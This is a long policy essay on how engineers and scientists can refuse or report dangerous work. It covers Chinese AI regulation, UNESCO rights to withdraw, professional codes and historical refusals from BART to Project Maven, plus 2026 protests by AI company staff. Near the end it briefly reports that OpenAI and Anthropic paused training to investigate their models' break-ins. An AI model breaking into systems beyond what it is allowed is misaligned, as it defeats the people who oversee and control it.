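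This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Chinese state punishes whatever reaches the public. The volunteers publicly accused companies, and by implication the officials who had failed to stop them, and regulators mostly responded by enforcing the pollution limits. But the central government had set those limits, published the data and invited complaints. The volunteers also didn't work for the polluting companies, so the companies couldn't fire them. Complying also cost little, because almost all the large plants on the inspections that the researchers joined already owned the equipment they needed and had sometimes switched it off to save money.

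### An engineer at a Chinese frontier developer

For the Chinese engineer who believes that the company will be unable to control its next model, the most obvious route is to appeal directly to the ethics committee. The engineer would do best to allege a specific breach, such as the company starting without a review, going beyond what the committee approved or hiding a change in the risks. Each of these breaks the rules whether or not the engineer is right about the model.

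Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities* reports that these projects include highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. A general-purpose model still in training might not need this review, because nobody has yet decided where to use it.

China's other AI rules mostly concern services for the public. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's survey of these rules, explains that providers of services that could influence public opinion must register their algorithms and carry out security assessments. An engineer could report a company for skipping these steps. The rules would be little help against a dangerous model that the company used only internally.

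Voluntary promises add even less protection for people who report dangers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams and test their models for dangers, but the main commitments did not include protection for employees who report a broken promise. Unlike the published frameworks of large developers in California, these commitments are not backed by law, so a company that ignores them may face only damage to its reputation.

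The engineer could also go to a regulator, whose response would depend partly on what the government wanted from the company. Under the State Council's 2019 guidelines, officials should be tolerant towards new industries and allow an "observation period" for those they do not yet understand, but supervise strictly where the potential risks are large. Officials could cite either principle when deciding how to treat a frontier model. If they behaved like the pollution regulators, they would be reluctant to obstruct a company that local leaders valued.

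Public pressure might overcome that reluctance, but the engineer would have trouble creating it safely. The public cannot see when a model is becoming dangerous, so a convincing post would probably have to reveal internal test results. The company could treat doing so as theft of trade secrets, and the police could treat the post as a rumour. The engineer may also be unable to go abroad to speak, since the authorities have reportedly restricted travel by some AI staff.

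The government could make reporting safer fairly quickly. In 2025 it extended rewards to drug and medical-device insiders through a single notice that took effect the day officials issued it. A similar notice for AI could cover serious dangers as well as breaches, as the 2019 guidelines suggest. Such a notice would work best against a company that was hiding a danger from the government. If the government knew of the danger and wanted the model anyway, the engineer would have nobody to report to.

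No employee of a Chinese frontier developer is publicly known to have reported that a model was dangerous, though some may have done so confidentially. The nearest public example concerns honesty rather than safety. In July 2025 an anonymous author who claimed to work on Pangu, Huawei's family of AI models, accused the team of passing off rivals' models as its own. Huawei had already denied a similar accusation from outside the company. The author published the account on GitHub, an American-owned site for sharing code.

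## Professional codes and scientific bodies

Managers can easily dismiss a lone objector's view as personal opinion. A professional code lets the objector cite a standard that colleagues accepted before the dispute began. Courts may take such a standard seriously, and even the New Jersey judges who ruled against Grace Pierce accepted that a code could sometimes make a firing unlawful. The association that wrote the code may also support members who follow it.

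Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder were engineers on BART, a new railway around San Francisco with automatically controlled trains. They doubted that the control system was safe, and when their managers did not act, they told a member of the railway's board. BART dismissed them in March 1972. That October a train failed to stop at Fremont station and ran off the end of the track. The three men sued. Almost three years after their dismissal, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) filed a brief supporting them, which argued that their contracts implicitly included a duty to protect the public. The engineers settled for a reported $75,000 before any court ruled on that argument.

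### The right to withdraw in UNESCO and UN texts

In November 2017, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018). It gives researchers a broad right to withdraw from a project "if their conscience so dictates" where science or technology undermines human welfare, dignity and human rights, or is "dual use", meaning that it has both peaceful and hostile uses. Much AI research would probably count as dual use. Researchers also have a right and a responsibility to report their concerns, and employers should protect them from retribution. The text covers public and private employers.

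Employers may depart from these rights if they specify the exceptions "as explicitly and narrowly as possible". A weapons laboratory could therefore announce in advance that its staff may not withdraw from certain projects.

The 2017 text replaced a 1974 recommendation that let researchers withdraw only "in the last resort" and did not expressly give them a right to report. Donders and Tararas point out in *Mainstreaming Science and Human Rights in UNESCO* that the 1974 text also let states make exceptions. The World Federation of Scientific Workers (WFSW) says the 1974 text largely followed its proposals, but its *Declaration on the rights of scientific workers* (1969) focuses on pay, working conditions and trade unions, and contains no right to withdraw. During the later revision, the UK National Commission for UNESCO asked in its *UK submission to the UNESCO review of the Recommendation*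 for protection for whistleblowers and clear coverage of researchers in private companies.

About 195 states adopted UNESCO's 2017 recommendation, according to India Education Diary's *National Reporting on the 2017 UNESCO Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers*. China and the United States were both UNESCO members at the time, although the United States is due to leave at the end of December 2026. Because the recommendation is not a treaty, a researcher cannot sue a government for ignoring it.

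A related right has a firmer legal basis in a treaty. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires states to respect the freedom that scientific research needs. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) interprets this freedom as including a right to withdraw from projects on grounds of conscience. Unlike UNESCO, the committee does not limit the right to projects that are dual use or undermine human welfare. States may restrict the right only by law, in proportion to a legitimate aim, and to promote "the general welfare in a democratic society".

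China ratified the covenant in 2001, while the United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it. The Chinese engineer therefore has, on paper, a stronger claim under international law than the Californian one. The committee's interpretation is influential but does not itself bind states. Individuals can complain to the committee only if their country has accepted a separate protocol, which Germany has done and China has not.

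States report to UNESCO on the recommendation every four years, and UNESCO staff combine these self-assessments into a single report for the member states (UNESCO, 2019). A state's response to the recommendation can involve little effort. In 1975 a British minister told Parliament that the government had informed its departments of the 1974 text, which would in turn inform research bodies (Hansard, 1975).

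More recent discussions have concentrated on other parts of the recommendation. Sweden's delegation welcomed the latest implementation report in November 2025 and noted that many states stressed open science, citizen involvement and access to data, according to Public & Science Sweden's *Public & Science champions academic freedom at UNESCO's General Conference* (2025). UNESCO's draft call to action on scientists' freedom and safety (2024) covers harassment, freedom of movement and research in wartime, but not withdrawal on grounds of conscience. The UN committee complained in 2020 that science was among the parts of the covenant that states covered least in their reports. This makes it hard to tell whether any researcher has successfully used the right to withdraw.

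Scientific bodies have also endorsed parts of this right. The International Science Council, which has member organisations in China and the United States, accepts in *The right to participate in and benefit from science* that individuals may refuse to collaborate with others on grounds of conscience, as long as they do not discriminate. It adds that retaliation against people who report misconduct can violate the right to science.

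### American and Chinese codes compared

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is an international society, based in New York, for computer scientists. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed American engineers. The table compares their codes and the IEEE's with four Chinese texts.

| Code | Refusing work | Reporting danger | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
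| ACM Code of Ethics (2018) | Permitted; members' own ethical judgement is the final guide to accepting an assignment | Required; members may need to blow the whistle if leaders do not act | ACM can expel members |
| IEEE Code of Ethics | Not mentioned | Required, promptly, for dangers to the public | IEEE can expel members |
| NSPE Code of Ethics | Required if a client insists on plans that breach engineering standards | Required if someone overrules the engineer and endangers life or property | State boards enforce similar rules and can revoke licences |
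| Chinese Academy of Sciences declaration (2007) | Scientists should change or stop work they find dangerous | Scientists should alert society if they cannot decide alone what to do | None specified |
| National ethical norms for AI (2021) | Developers should not do unethical AI research | Users should report safety flaws | None specified |
| Party and State Council opinions on science ethics (2022) | Researchers should "resist" breaches of ethics requirements | Required for such breaches | Employers and government departments |
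| Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines (2021) | Not mentioned | Institutions should monitor threats | Voluntary |

Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and an international network of academies wrote the Tianjin guidelines. The guidelines ask scientists to consider how others could misuse biological research, but leave it to each country or institution to turn this into rules.

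The Chinese texts ask for more than obedience. The 2007 declaration goes further than the IEEE's code by asking scientists to stop dangerous work themselves. The 2022 opinions make it a duty to report breaches of official ethics requirements, but that duty does not help an engineer who objects to a project the government has approved. ACM members, by contrast, can appeal to their own judgement even when the work is legal.

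China's scientific associations are also less able to defend an objector against the state. Most national societies belong to the China Association for Science and Technology, which works under the Communist Party's leadership. Under its 2017 rules of conduct, scientists should serve the country and oppose research misconduct such as plagiarism. An association like this would struggle to support a member against a ministry, though it could support one against a dishonest laboratory.

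American enforcement is weak for a different reason. ACM membership is voluntary, so an expelled member can keep building AI models. A state engineering board can end a career, but most American engineers in industry do not need a licence. The national body that sets licensing exams introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

### Doctors and the execution of Michael Morales

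California planned to execute Michael Morales, a convicted murderer, just after midnight on 21 February 2006. The state used three drugs, the first to make the prisoner unconscious, the second to paralyse him and the third to stop his heart. If the first drug failed, he might feel extreme pain without being able to show it. A federal judge, Jeremy Fogel, therefore told the state either to use only drugs that cause unconsciousness or to have a qualified person check that Morales was unconscious. If the state did neither, the execution would have to wait for a full hearing.

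The state found two anaesthesiologists willing to attend. The code of the American Medical Association (AMA) forbids doctors to take part in executions, but the two had apparently expected only to observe. An appeal court's order then made clear that they would have to step in if Morales woke or seemed to be in pain. They considered this unethical and withdrew shortly before the execution was due.

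Officials tried to go ahead that evening with an overdose of the sedative alone. Fogel required a licensed medical professional to inject it, and the prison could not find anyone willing before the death warrant expired at midnight. California has not executed anyone since, though later court cases and a moratorium by the governor also explain this.

The AMA's rule had existed for decades without stopping executions, and doctors had attended some of them. In Morales's case, the refusal stopped the execution because a court had required medical participation and the state had only a day to find a replacement. The code made replacements scarce, since many doctors shared the objection or feared for their reputations.

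A government can sometimes remove such a veto by law. In 2007 North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline doctors who took part in executions. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the board could not discipline them, because a statute required a doctor to be present. The American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body, warned in 2010 that anaesthesiologists who took part in executions could lose their certification. Many hospitals require this certification, so a doctor could lose work even where the state approved of the execution.

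### Semyon Gluzman and Soviet psychiatry

The Soviet authorities also needed doctors' signatures to confine a dissident to a psychiatric hospital, because a panel of psychiatrists first had to diagnose a mental illness. In 1969 a panel in Tashkent examined Pyotr Grigorenko, a former general who campaigned for human rights, and found him sane. The authorities sent him to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, where a second panel declared him mentally ill.

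Semyon Gluzman, a young psychiatrist in Kyiv, contested this diagnosis in 1971. He had no access to Grigorenko, so he relied on documents and accounts from people who knew him. His report, which concluded that Grigorenko was sane, circulated secretly. In 1972 a court sentenced Gluzman to seven years in a labour camp and three in internal exile for anti-Soviet agitation.

The official rules of Gluzman's profession gave him little to appeal to. Since 1971, new Soviet doctors had sworn an oath to follow communist morality and to remember their responsibility to the people and the Soviet state. His support came from abroad. In 1977, the World Psychiatric Association condemned the Soviet abuse of psychiatry by 90 votes to 88. It also adopted a declaration that psychiatrists must refuse demands that conflict with science or ethics. The Soviet psychiatric society resigned in early 1983, facing likely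 expulsion. The association readmitted it in 1989, after Soviet delegates acknowledged that political abuse had occurred.

The pressure came too late to spare Gluzman, who served his full sentence. By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev was also reforming the Soviet Union and releasing dissidents, so it is hard to say how much the psychiatrists achieved. They had some influence because the Soviet psychiatric society wanted international recognition. Foreign professional bodies would have less influence over a secret laboratory whose scientists neither publish nor attend conferences.

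### Silence before the gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese health rules from 2003 already prohibited this kind of editing for reproduction, and most scientists abroad thought it far too risky. Several people had known of his plans for months.

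Some of the scientists who knew of He Jiankui's work were in the United States. Michael Deem of Rice University, He's former doctoral supervisor, told the Associated Press that he had been in China when participants gave their consent. Deem's lawyers later denied that he had done research on human subjects. Matthew Porteus of Stanford learned of the plan in early 2018, told He that it was reckless and urged him to consult senior Chinese scientists. Stephen Quake, also of Stanford, had advised He to get ethical approval, and a university inquiry cleared Quake of misconduct. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate in Massachusetts, heard about the pregnancy in April. Mello replied that He was risking the child's health and asked not to be kept informed, but remained an adviser to one of He's companies.

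None of the American scientists whom He Jiankui had told about his experiment raised a public alarm. They had little reason to fear the police, and their universities probably would not have dismissed them for speaking out. But some believed that He Jiankui would listen to them, and scientists usually keep what colleagues tell them about unpublished work confidential. It was also unclear whom an American scientist should contact about an experiment in Shenzhen.

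Members of He's team in China also knew about the experiment. A court found that He and two colleagues had forged ethics documents, and some of the clinic's staff apparently did not know that the embryos had been edited. In December 2019 the court sentenced He to three years in prison and the two colleagues to shorter terms, one of them suspended.

Within a day of He Jiankui's experiment becoming public, 122 Chinese scientists had signed an online statement calling it crazy, and scientific societies soon condemned it too. But the twins had already been born. Criticising He also carried little political risk, since the government had started an investigation and showed no sign of defending him.

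People kept quiet in both countries, so fear of the state cannot explain their silence. The codes described what was wrong but gave scientists no one to report it to. In 2020 an international commission convened by the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society proposed a body that would receive concerns about such experiments and pass them to national authorities. The World Health Organization's advisers recommended a confidential reporting channel the following year. A similar channel for AI would help most in a case like Porteus's, where the person who knows about the danger works in another country and has no employer to report to.

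### Required signatures for AI

AI research has no equivalent of the medical or engineering licence, even for training a frontier model in California or Beijing, and no professional body can bar a reckless researcher from the field. Approval rules exist, but American companies generally write their own, and Chinese companies usually appoint the ethics committees that review their work.

A required signature works as a veto only if the project cannot keep looking until someone signs. Suppose that m people are qualified to sign, that the project may ask all of them, and that each independently refuses with probability q. The chance that the veto holds is

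P(veto holds) = qᵐ

If each person is 90% likely to refuse, the chance of a project being blocked is 90% with one possible signer, 35% with ten, and about 0.5% with fifty. But if a shared code raises each person's chance of refusing to 99%, the chance of blocking the project is 61% even with fifty possible signers. California could in theory have asked thousands of doctors, but few would have agreed and it had only hours. The Soviet authorities had time to consult a second panel and knew which institute to choose.

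An AI law could make it harder for a company to keep asking engineers until one agrees to sign. The law could have an outside body choose the signer, require the company to disclose earlier refusals to anyone it asks next, and let the outside body suspend people who sign carelessly. The risk of losing a licence would also give engineers a good reason to cite when refusing a manager who demanded a signature.

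The main objection is that nobody yet knows what the signature should certify. A structural engineer can check a bridge against accepted load calculations, but AI researchers have no accepted test of whether people can keep a powerful model under control. The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 for a similar reason, fearing that licences would lead the public to expect more than the profession could deliver. A signature could still certify simpler facts on which two competent engineers should usually agree, such as whether the company ran the tests it had promised and reported all the results.

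Licensing is also more dangerous where the state controls the licensing body. In early 2021 Chinese officials revoked the licences of Lu Siwei and Ren Quanniu, lawyers who had tried to represent Hong Kong activists caught fleeing by boat. Requiring AI researchers to hold a licence would let the same government end an objector's career without bringing a criminal charge.

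## Collective refusal by scientists and AI staff in democracies

AI researchers have no licensing body to back them, but they can refuse together, which spreads the risk of dismissal. If a company is prepared to dismiss five people over a dispute, someone who refuses alone will probably lose their job, while 500 people who refuse together face an average risk of 1%. The organisers' risk is higher, since managers can usually work out who they are. Staff can also see from a joint letter how many colleagues agree with them, which they would otherwise have to guess. Refusing together also threatens the company's supply of labour, because managers may be able to replace one engineer in a few months but not a whole department.

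### How one missing person can stop a cascade

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, a 1978 paper by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, explains why similar groups can behave very differently. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose the thresholds in a team of ten researchers are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The researcher with threshold 0 refuses whatever the others do. That is enough for the one with threshold 1 to refuse, their two refusals are enough for the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have refused.

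Now suppose the researcher with threshold 2 leaves, and the company hires someone with threshold 3. The first two people still refuse, but everyone else is waiting for at least three, so the cascade stops. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. An outsider who saw two refusals out of ten would probably conclude that the other eight approved of the work.

| Team | Thresholds | Number who refuse |
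|---|---|---|
| Original team | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| One member replaced | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 2 |
| One member replaced, with a pledge that takes effect at four signatures | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Original team, everyone slightly more afraid | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0 |

The pledge works because the two researchers with threshold 3 are waiting for each other to refuse. If nobody has to refuse until four people have signed, both can sign safely, and their refusals lead the rest to refuse.

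The economist Timur Kuran used a similar model to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. People who fear punishment hide what they think, so neither they nor the government know how close a cascade is. In the last row of the table, all ten researchers dislike the work as much as before, but nobody is willing to refuse first. A government can therefore prevent collective refusal by frightening only the few people who would otherwise start it.

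Real people don't have fixed thresholds, and they care about who has signed as well as how many. A senior director's signature may persuade more people than those of ten new graduates.

### The Göttingen Eighteen

In April 1957 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery and argued that the country's new army should have them. On 12 April, eighteen leading nuclear scientists published a reply, including the four Nobel laureates Max Born, Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max von Laue. They wrote that a single tactical weapon could be as destructive as the Hiroshima bomb, and that none of them would help to make, test or use nuclear weapons. Several of them had already raised the matter privately with the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss.

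Adenauer was annoyed, but within a week he invited five of the scientists to Bonn. After the meeting the government confirmed that West Germany would not make nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask for the scientists' help.

West Germany had already made this promise to its allies in 1954, as part of the agreement that let it rearm, so the declaration did not cause it. The dispute was over whether the German army would be equipped to fire American nuclear weapons, and the scientists lost. Adenauer's party won an absolute majority in September 1957. In March 1958 parliament voted to give the army the means to deliver nuclear weapons, while the United States kept control of the warheads.

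The government never tested the refusal. Strauss held secret talks with France and Italy about developing nuclear weapons together, but Charles de Gaulle ended them in 1958. If the talks had succeeded, West Germany might have needed the eighteen, because it had few other nuclear physicists of their rank. The eighteen most clearly influenced public debate, by giving scientific authority to the protests against nuclear arms that the Social Democrats and trade unions organised in 1958. They took little personal risk, as most had secure posts and the group's fame protected them all.

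### The pledge against Star Wars

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars. Two years later, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began asking colleagues to pledge not to seek or accept money from the programme. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the professors in the twenty leading physics departments.

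The objection that others will replace those who refuse was strongest in this case, because the programme could mostly do without them. Weapons laboratories and defence contractors did most of the research, and officials still received more university proposals than they could fund.

In June 1985 David Parnas, a prominent software engineer, resigned from a panel that advised the programme on computing and paid him $1,000 a day. He argued in eight short papers that nobody would have grounds to trust the software, because it would have to work the first time, against an enemy trying to defeat it, and could not be tested beforehand under realistic conditions. Parnas had worked on military software for years and did not object to defence work in general, which made his criticism hard to dismiss as pacifism.

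The other panel members continued their work and reported in December that the software was feasible if designers made the system less centralised. They also criticised the designs that contractors had proposed. Supporters of the programme had to answer Parnas in public debates and before Congress, but they could continue with it.

Congress gave the programme less money than Reagan asked for, and the scientists' opposition probably helped members who wanted to cut it. But those members also worried about the budget deficit and arms control treaties, and annual spending still more than doubled between 1985 and 1987. The government ended the programme in 1993, which the collapse of the Soviet Union explains much better than the scientists' pledge seven years earlier.

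### Google and Project Maven

The 2018 protest at Google changed the employer's decision more directly. That March, news emerged that Google was helping with Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees, roughly one in twenty, signed a petition against it and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. In October, it also withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

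Google probably would not have left Maven without the protest. But the contract was worth only a few million dollars, so Google lost little money by giving way. The project continued without Google. The Next Web says Palantir took over, while Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, names Amazon and Microsoft. Maven has since become a core military system with funding for several years ahead. The employees ended Google's part in the project, but there is no sign that they slowed it for long.

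That year, fifty other researchers promised to stop all collaboration with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. Belfield recounts that the institute soon said it would not work on such weapons. The boycotters did not work there, so the institute could not dismiss them. How much the boycott changed is uncertain, because the institute could give this assurance without cancelling a project it had publicly defended.

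### What researchers said they would do

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. Of those contacted, 17% (524 people) responded. Among respondents, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. Most respondents (59%) supported Google's decision to leave Maven, and 9% opposed it.

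31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Among those who opposed such work, 75% said they would avoid doing it themselves and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing.

If 31% of a large team left, most projects that needed 80% of their staff would stall. But the figure includes people who would only threaten to leave, and respondents risk nothing by saying so in a survey. The known resignations at Google in 2018 equaled about 0.3% of the number of people who signed the petition. Maven was not a fully autonomous weapon, and Google backed down before most employees had to decide whether to resign, so the true figure for a worse project could lie anywhere between 0.3% and 31%.

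The survey is much weaker on China. So few respondents did research there that Zhang and colleagues left them out of the comparison of trust in different militaries. The survey did include people with first degrees from China, though many of them may have worked elsewhere. Like other groups, they objected most to autonomous weapons and least to logistics. But they trusted the Chinese government, its military and Chinese technology companies more than graduates of American universities did.

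Later large surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked when AI will reach particular abilities and how dangerous it will be, rather than what work they would refuse to do. The 2019 figures therefore remain useful as history, but they predate the current generation of AI models and come from a sample that leaned towards universities. A new survey in China would also face Kuran's problem, that people who fear the consequences of an honest answer may not give one.

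### The letters of 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models, and Anthropic was refusing. Staff at its rivals Google and OpenAI wrote a joint letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to "stand together" against using their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* initially counted about 175 signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. The total later reached almost 900.

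OpenAI nevertheless signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, then supported Anthropic in court.

On 27 April, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported another letter, this one to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. More than 580 employees had signed it, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. They wanted Google to reject all classified work because the military would use the models on isolated networks, where the company could not see how they were being used. A third of the signatories asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation.

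Google agreed to the classified deal within days. On 1 May the US government named it among eight companies with such agreements, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported. By then the letter had about a thousand signatures, far fewer than the 2018 petition, although the company had roughly doubled in size since.

### Why the same company gave way once

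Managers who care only about the company's interests will give way to a protest if

expected loss from the protest > value of the contract + penalty for refusing it

All of these amounts had changed since 2018. The expected loss from a protest was probably smaller, because people who are worried about keeping their jobs are less likely to threaten to leave. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who had resigned over Maven said that layoffs had weakened technology workers and that companies now hoped AI could replace some of their engineers. In July, 4,500 Google workers signed a petition for protection against layoffs (ABC7 San Francisco, *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*, 2026).

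But this explanation fits Google DeepMind less well. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company's London researchers are hard to replace and that it has had no layoffs in years. Belfield predicted in 2020 that AI staff would keep their bargaining power as long as demand for them exceeded supply. The most specialised researchers lost even though demand for them still seems to exceed supply.

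Google had also made it harder for employees to find out how many of their colleagues agreed. After Maven, it closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. It never clearly told staff that it was negotiating the classified deal, and a DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues had not heard of the letter. In a threshold model, people who cannot see the first refusals do not join in, however strongly they object. Organisers of the petition about layoffs could still reach thousands of people, but union officials across the country helped them.

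The employees had also lost a written promise when Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote a post justifying the change by citing global competition over AI.

The other side of the inequality changed even more. Maven brought in a few million dollars, whereas the military market for AI is now worth tens of billions. Refusing also carried a penalty, since the Pentagon had just cut off Anthropic and declared it a supply chain risk. And because OpenAI, xAI and others had accepted similar terms, Google could argue that its refusal would achieve nothing. The joint letter in February was meant to prevent this, but it could work only if every company held out, and it failed once OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon.

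These changes happened together, so nobody can say precisely how much each mattered. The size of the market and the threat of punishment probably mattered most, because they would have outweighed even a protest as large as the one in 2018. OpenAI's experience suggests that protest can still win smaller concessions. After staff dissent and a customer boycott, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The boycott was probably decisive, since a company that sells to the public has more to lose from one than a company that sells mainly to governments.

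### The resignations of 2026

Some employees left when the letters failed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over the company's Pentagon deal. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director also left in June.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, first tried to change the decision from inside. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he lobbied Jeff Dean over lunch, drafted limits and oversight rules for government contracts, and finally messaged the chief executive. Google signed without evaluating the draft, and Turner announced his departure in July.

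Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, had signed the April letter. She stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, left the same month because he thought Google's oversight was too weak for military uses of AI and for the safe development of superintelligence.

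Liguori also made public a clause in her contract that barred her from criticising DeepMind for life. "People are afraid of retaliation," she told the BBC, in remarks that the Chinese news site Guancha translated. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind is preparing to change the clause for existing staff. So although her resignation did not end the military contract, it may make it easier for others to speak, as Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal at OpenAI did two years earlier.

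Other staff were more worried about losing control of AI. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. Nobody promised to stop working, so this was not a refusal. But one signatory, John Schulman, hoped it would create "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate, and a later refusal could not spread beyond its first few participants without such knowledge.

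LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and that David Robinson, who led work on safety systems at OpenAI, left by early October over the speed of development. Both companies responded to the wider alarm. Nolan reported that they had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins, but the pauses came before Coxon's resignation, and the break-ins were themselves a strong reason to pause. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

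A handful of people have publicly resigned over military work, compared with about a thousand who signed the April letter. Some others will have left quietly, but the share who resigned is still far below the 31% in Zhang's survey, and the loss of labour is much too small to matter to a company of Google's size.

### Unions, open letters and rival employers

DeepMind's London staff are trying to form a union, which could turn scattered refusals into a strike. On 12 November, two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which rules on union recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Between 1,000 and 1,200 employees would be covered. The unions complained that management had not taken earlier talks seriously, while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

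The organisers want a collective agreement that gives staff the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, which British employment law does not give them. DeepMind's lawyers reply that a union may bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. They have a point, because when the committee imposes recognition on an employer, the law requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. To persuade the company to discuss anything else, the union would need enough members willing to strike, and a strike over military contracts might not be legally protected.

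British law does help unions recruit. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) describes how a new right of access for unions led Google to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its offices. In the United States, only 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union. Liguori argues that the companies could not withstand a strike because their models need constant maintenance. That is probably true today, but it will become less so as AI takes over the maintenance, which is one reason the DeepMind organisers want to act now.

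China does not allow such a union. The only legal union, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, works under the Communist Party's leadership. In 2018, workers at Jasic Technology, a maker of welding equipment in Shenzhen, tried to organise a union branch that they would control themselves. Police detained several of the workers, and later dozens of students who had come to support them.

Open letters are also risky in China, though sometimes possible. In 2019 Chinese programmers started a protest on GitHub against working from nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week. More than 200,000 accounts endorsed it. Browsers made by several Chinese companies blocked the page, but the government left GitHub accessible, perhaps because the country's software industry depended on it. Two years later China's highest court declared such schedules illegal. The programmers had the advantage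 of asking companies to obey an existing labour law, and few had to give their names. A letter refusing to work on a military project would challenge the state, and it would have little influence unless readers could tell where the signatories worked.

Moving to a rival employer is also harder in China if officials can warn companies against hiring someone who left a project the state wants. In the United States, a researcher who quit Google over the classified deal could apply to Anthropic, which had turned down similar terms. But if the government's penalties eventually make every frontier developer accept those terms, a researcher who objects will have to leave frontier AI.

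## Scientists who declined work for authoritarian states

An engineer who leaves Google over a military contract can look for another employer. Soviet physicists in the 1940s had to work for the state or give up physics, and they could not go abroad without its permission. Even so, several scientists in authoritarian countries avoided work they did not want to do or spoke out against it, and their punishments ranged from almost nothing to torture.

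### Pyotr Kapitsa's letters to Stalin

Pyotr Kapitsa, a low-temperature physicist, spent thirteen years in Cambridge before the Soviet government stopped him from returning there in 1934. In August 1945, after Hiroshima, Stalin put his police chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Kapitsa became one of two scientists on its nine-member governing committee.

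Kapitsa asked Stalin to release him that October and again in November. He complained that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score. He wanted a cheaper and quicker route than copying the Americans, and he proposed that administrators' orders require a scientist's signature, which would have given scientists a veto inside the bomb project. Stalin let him leave the committee in December.

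Some people in the West later took Kapitsa's departure from the Soviet bomb project for a moral stand against nuclear weapons. David Holloway, in The New York Review of Books in 1990, traced that story to Beria, who had spread a rumour that Kapitsa was unpatriotic and did not want to work on the bomb. In his letters, Kapitsa objected to how Beria ran the project, not to its purpose. Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, suggests that even the requests to resign may have been rhetoric, and that Kapitsa was asking for more power.

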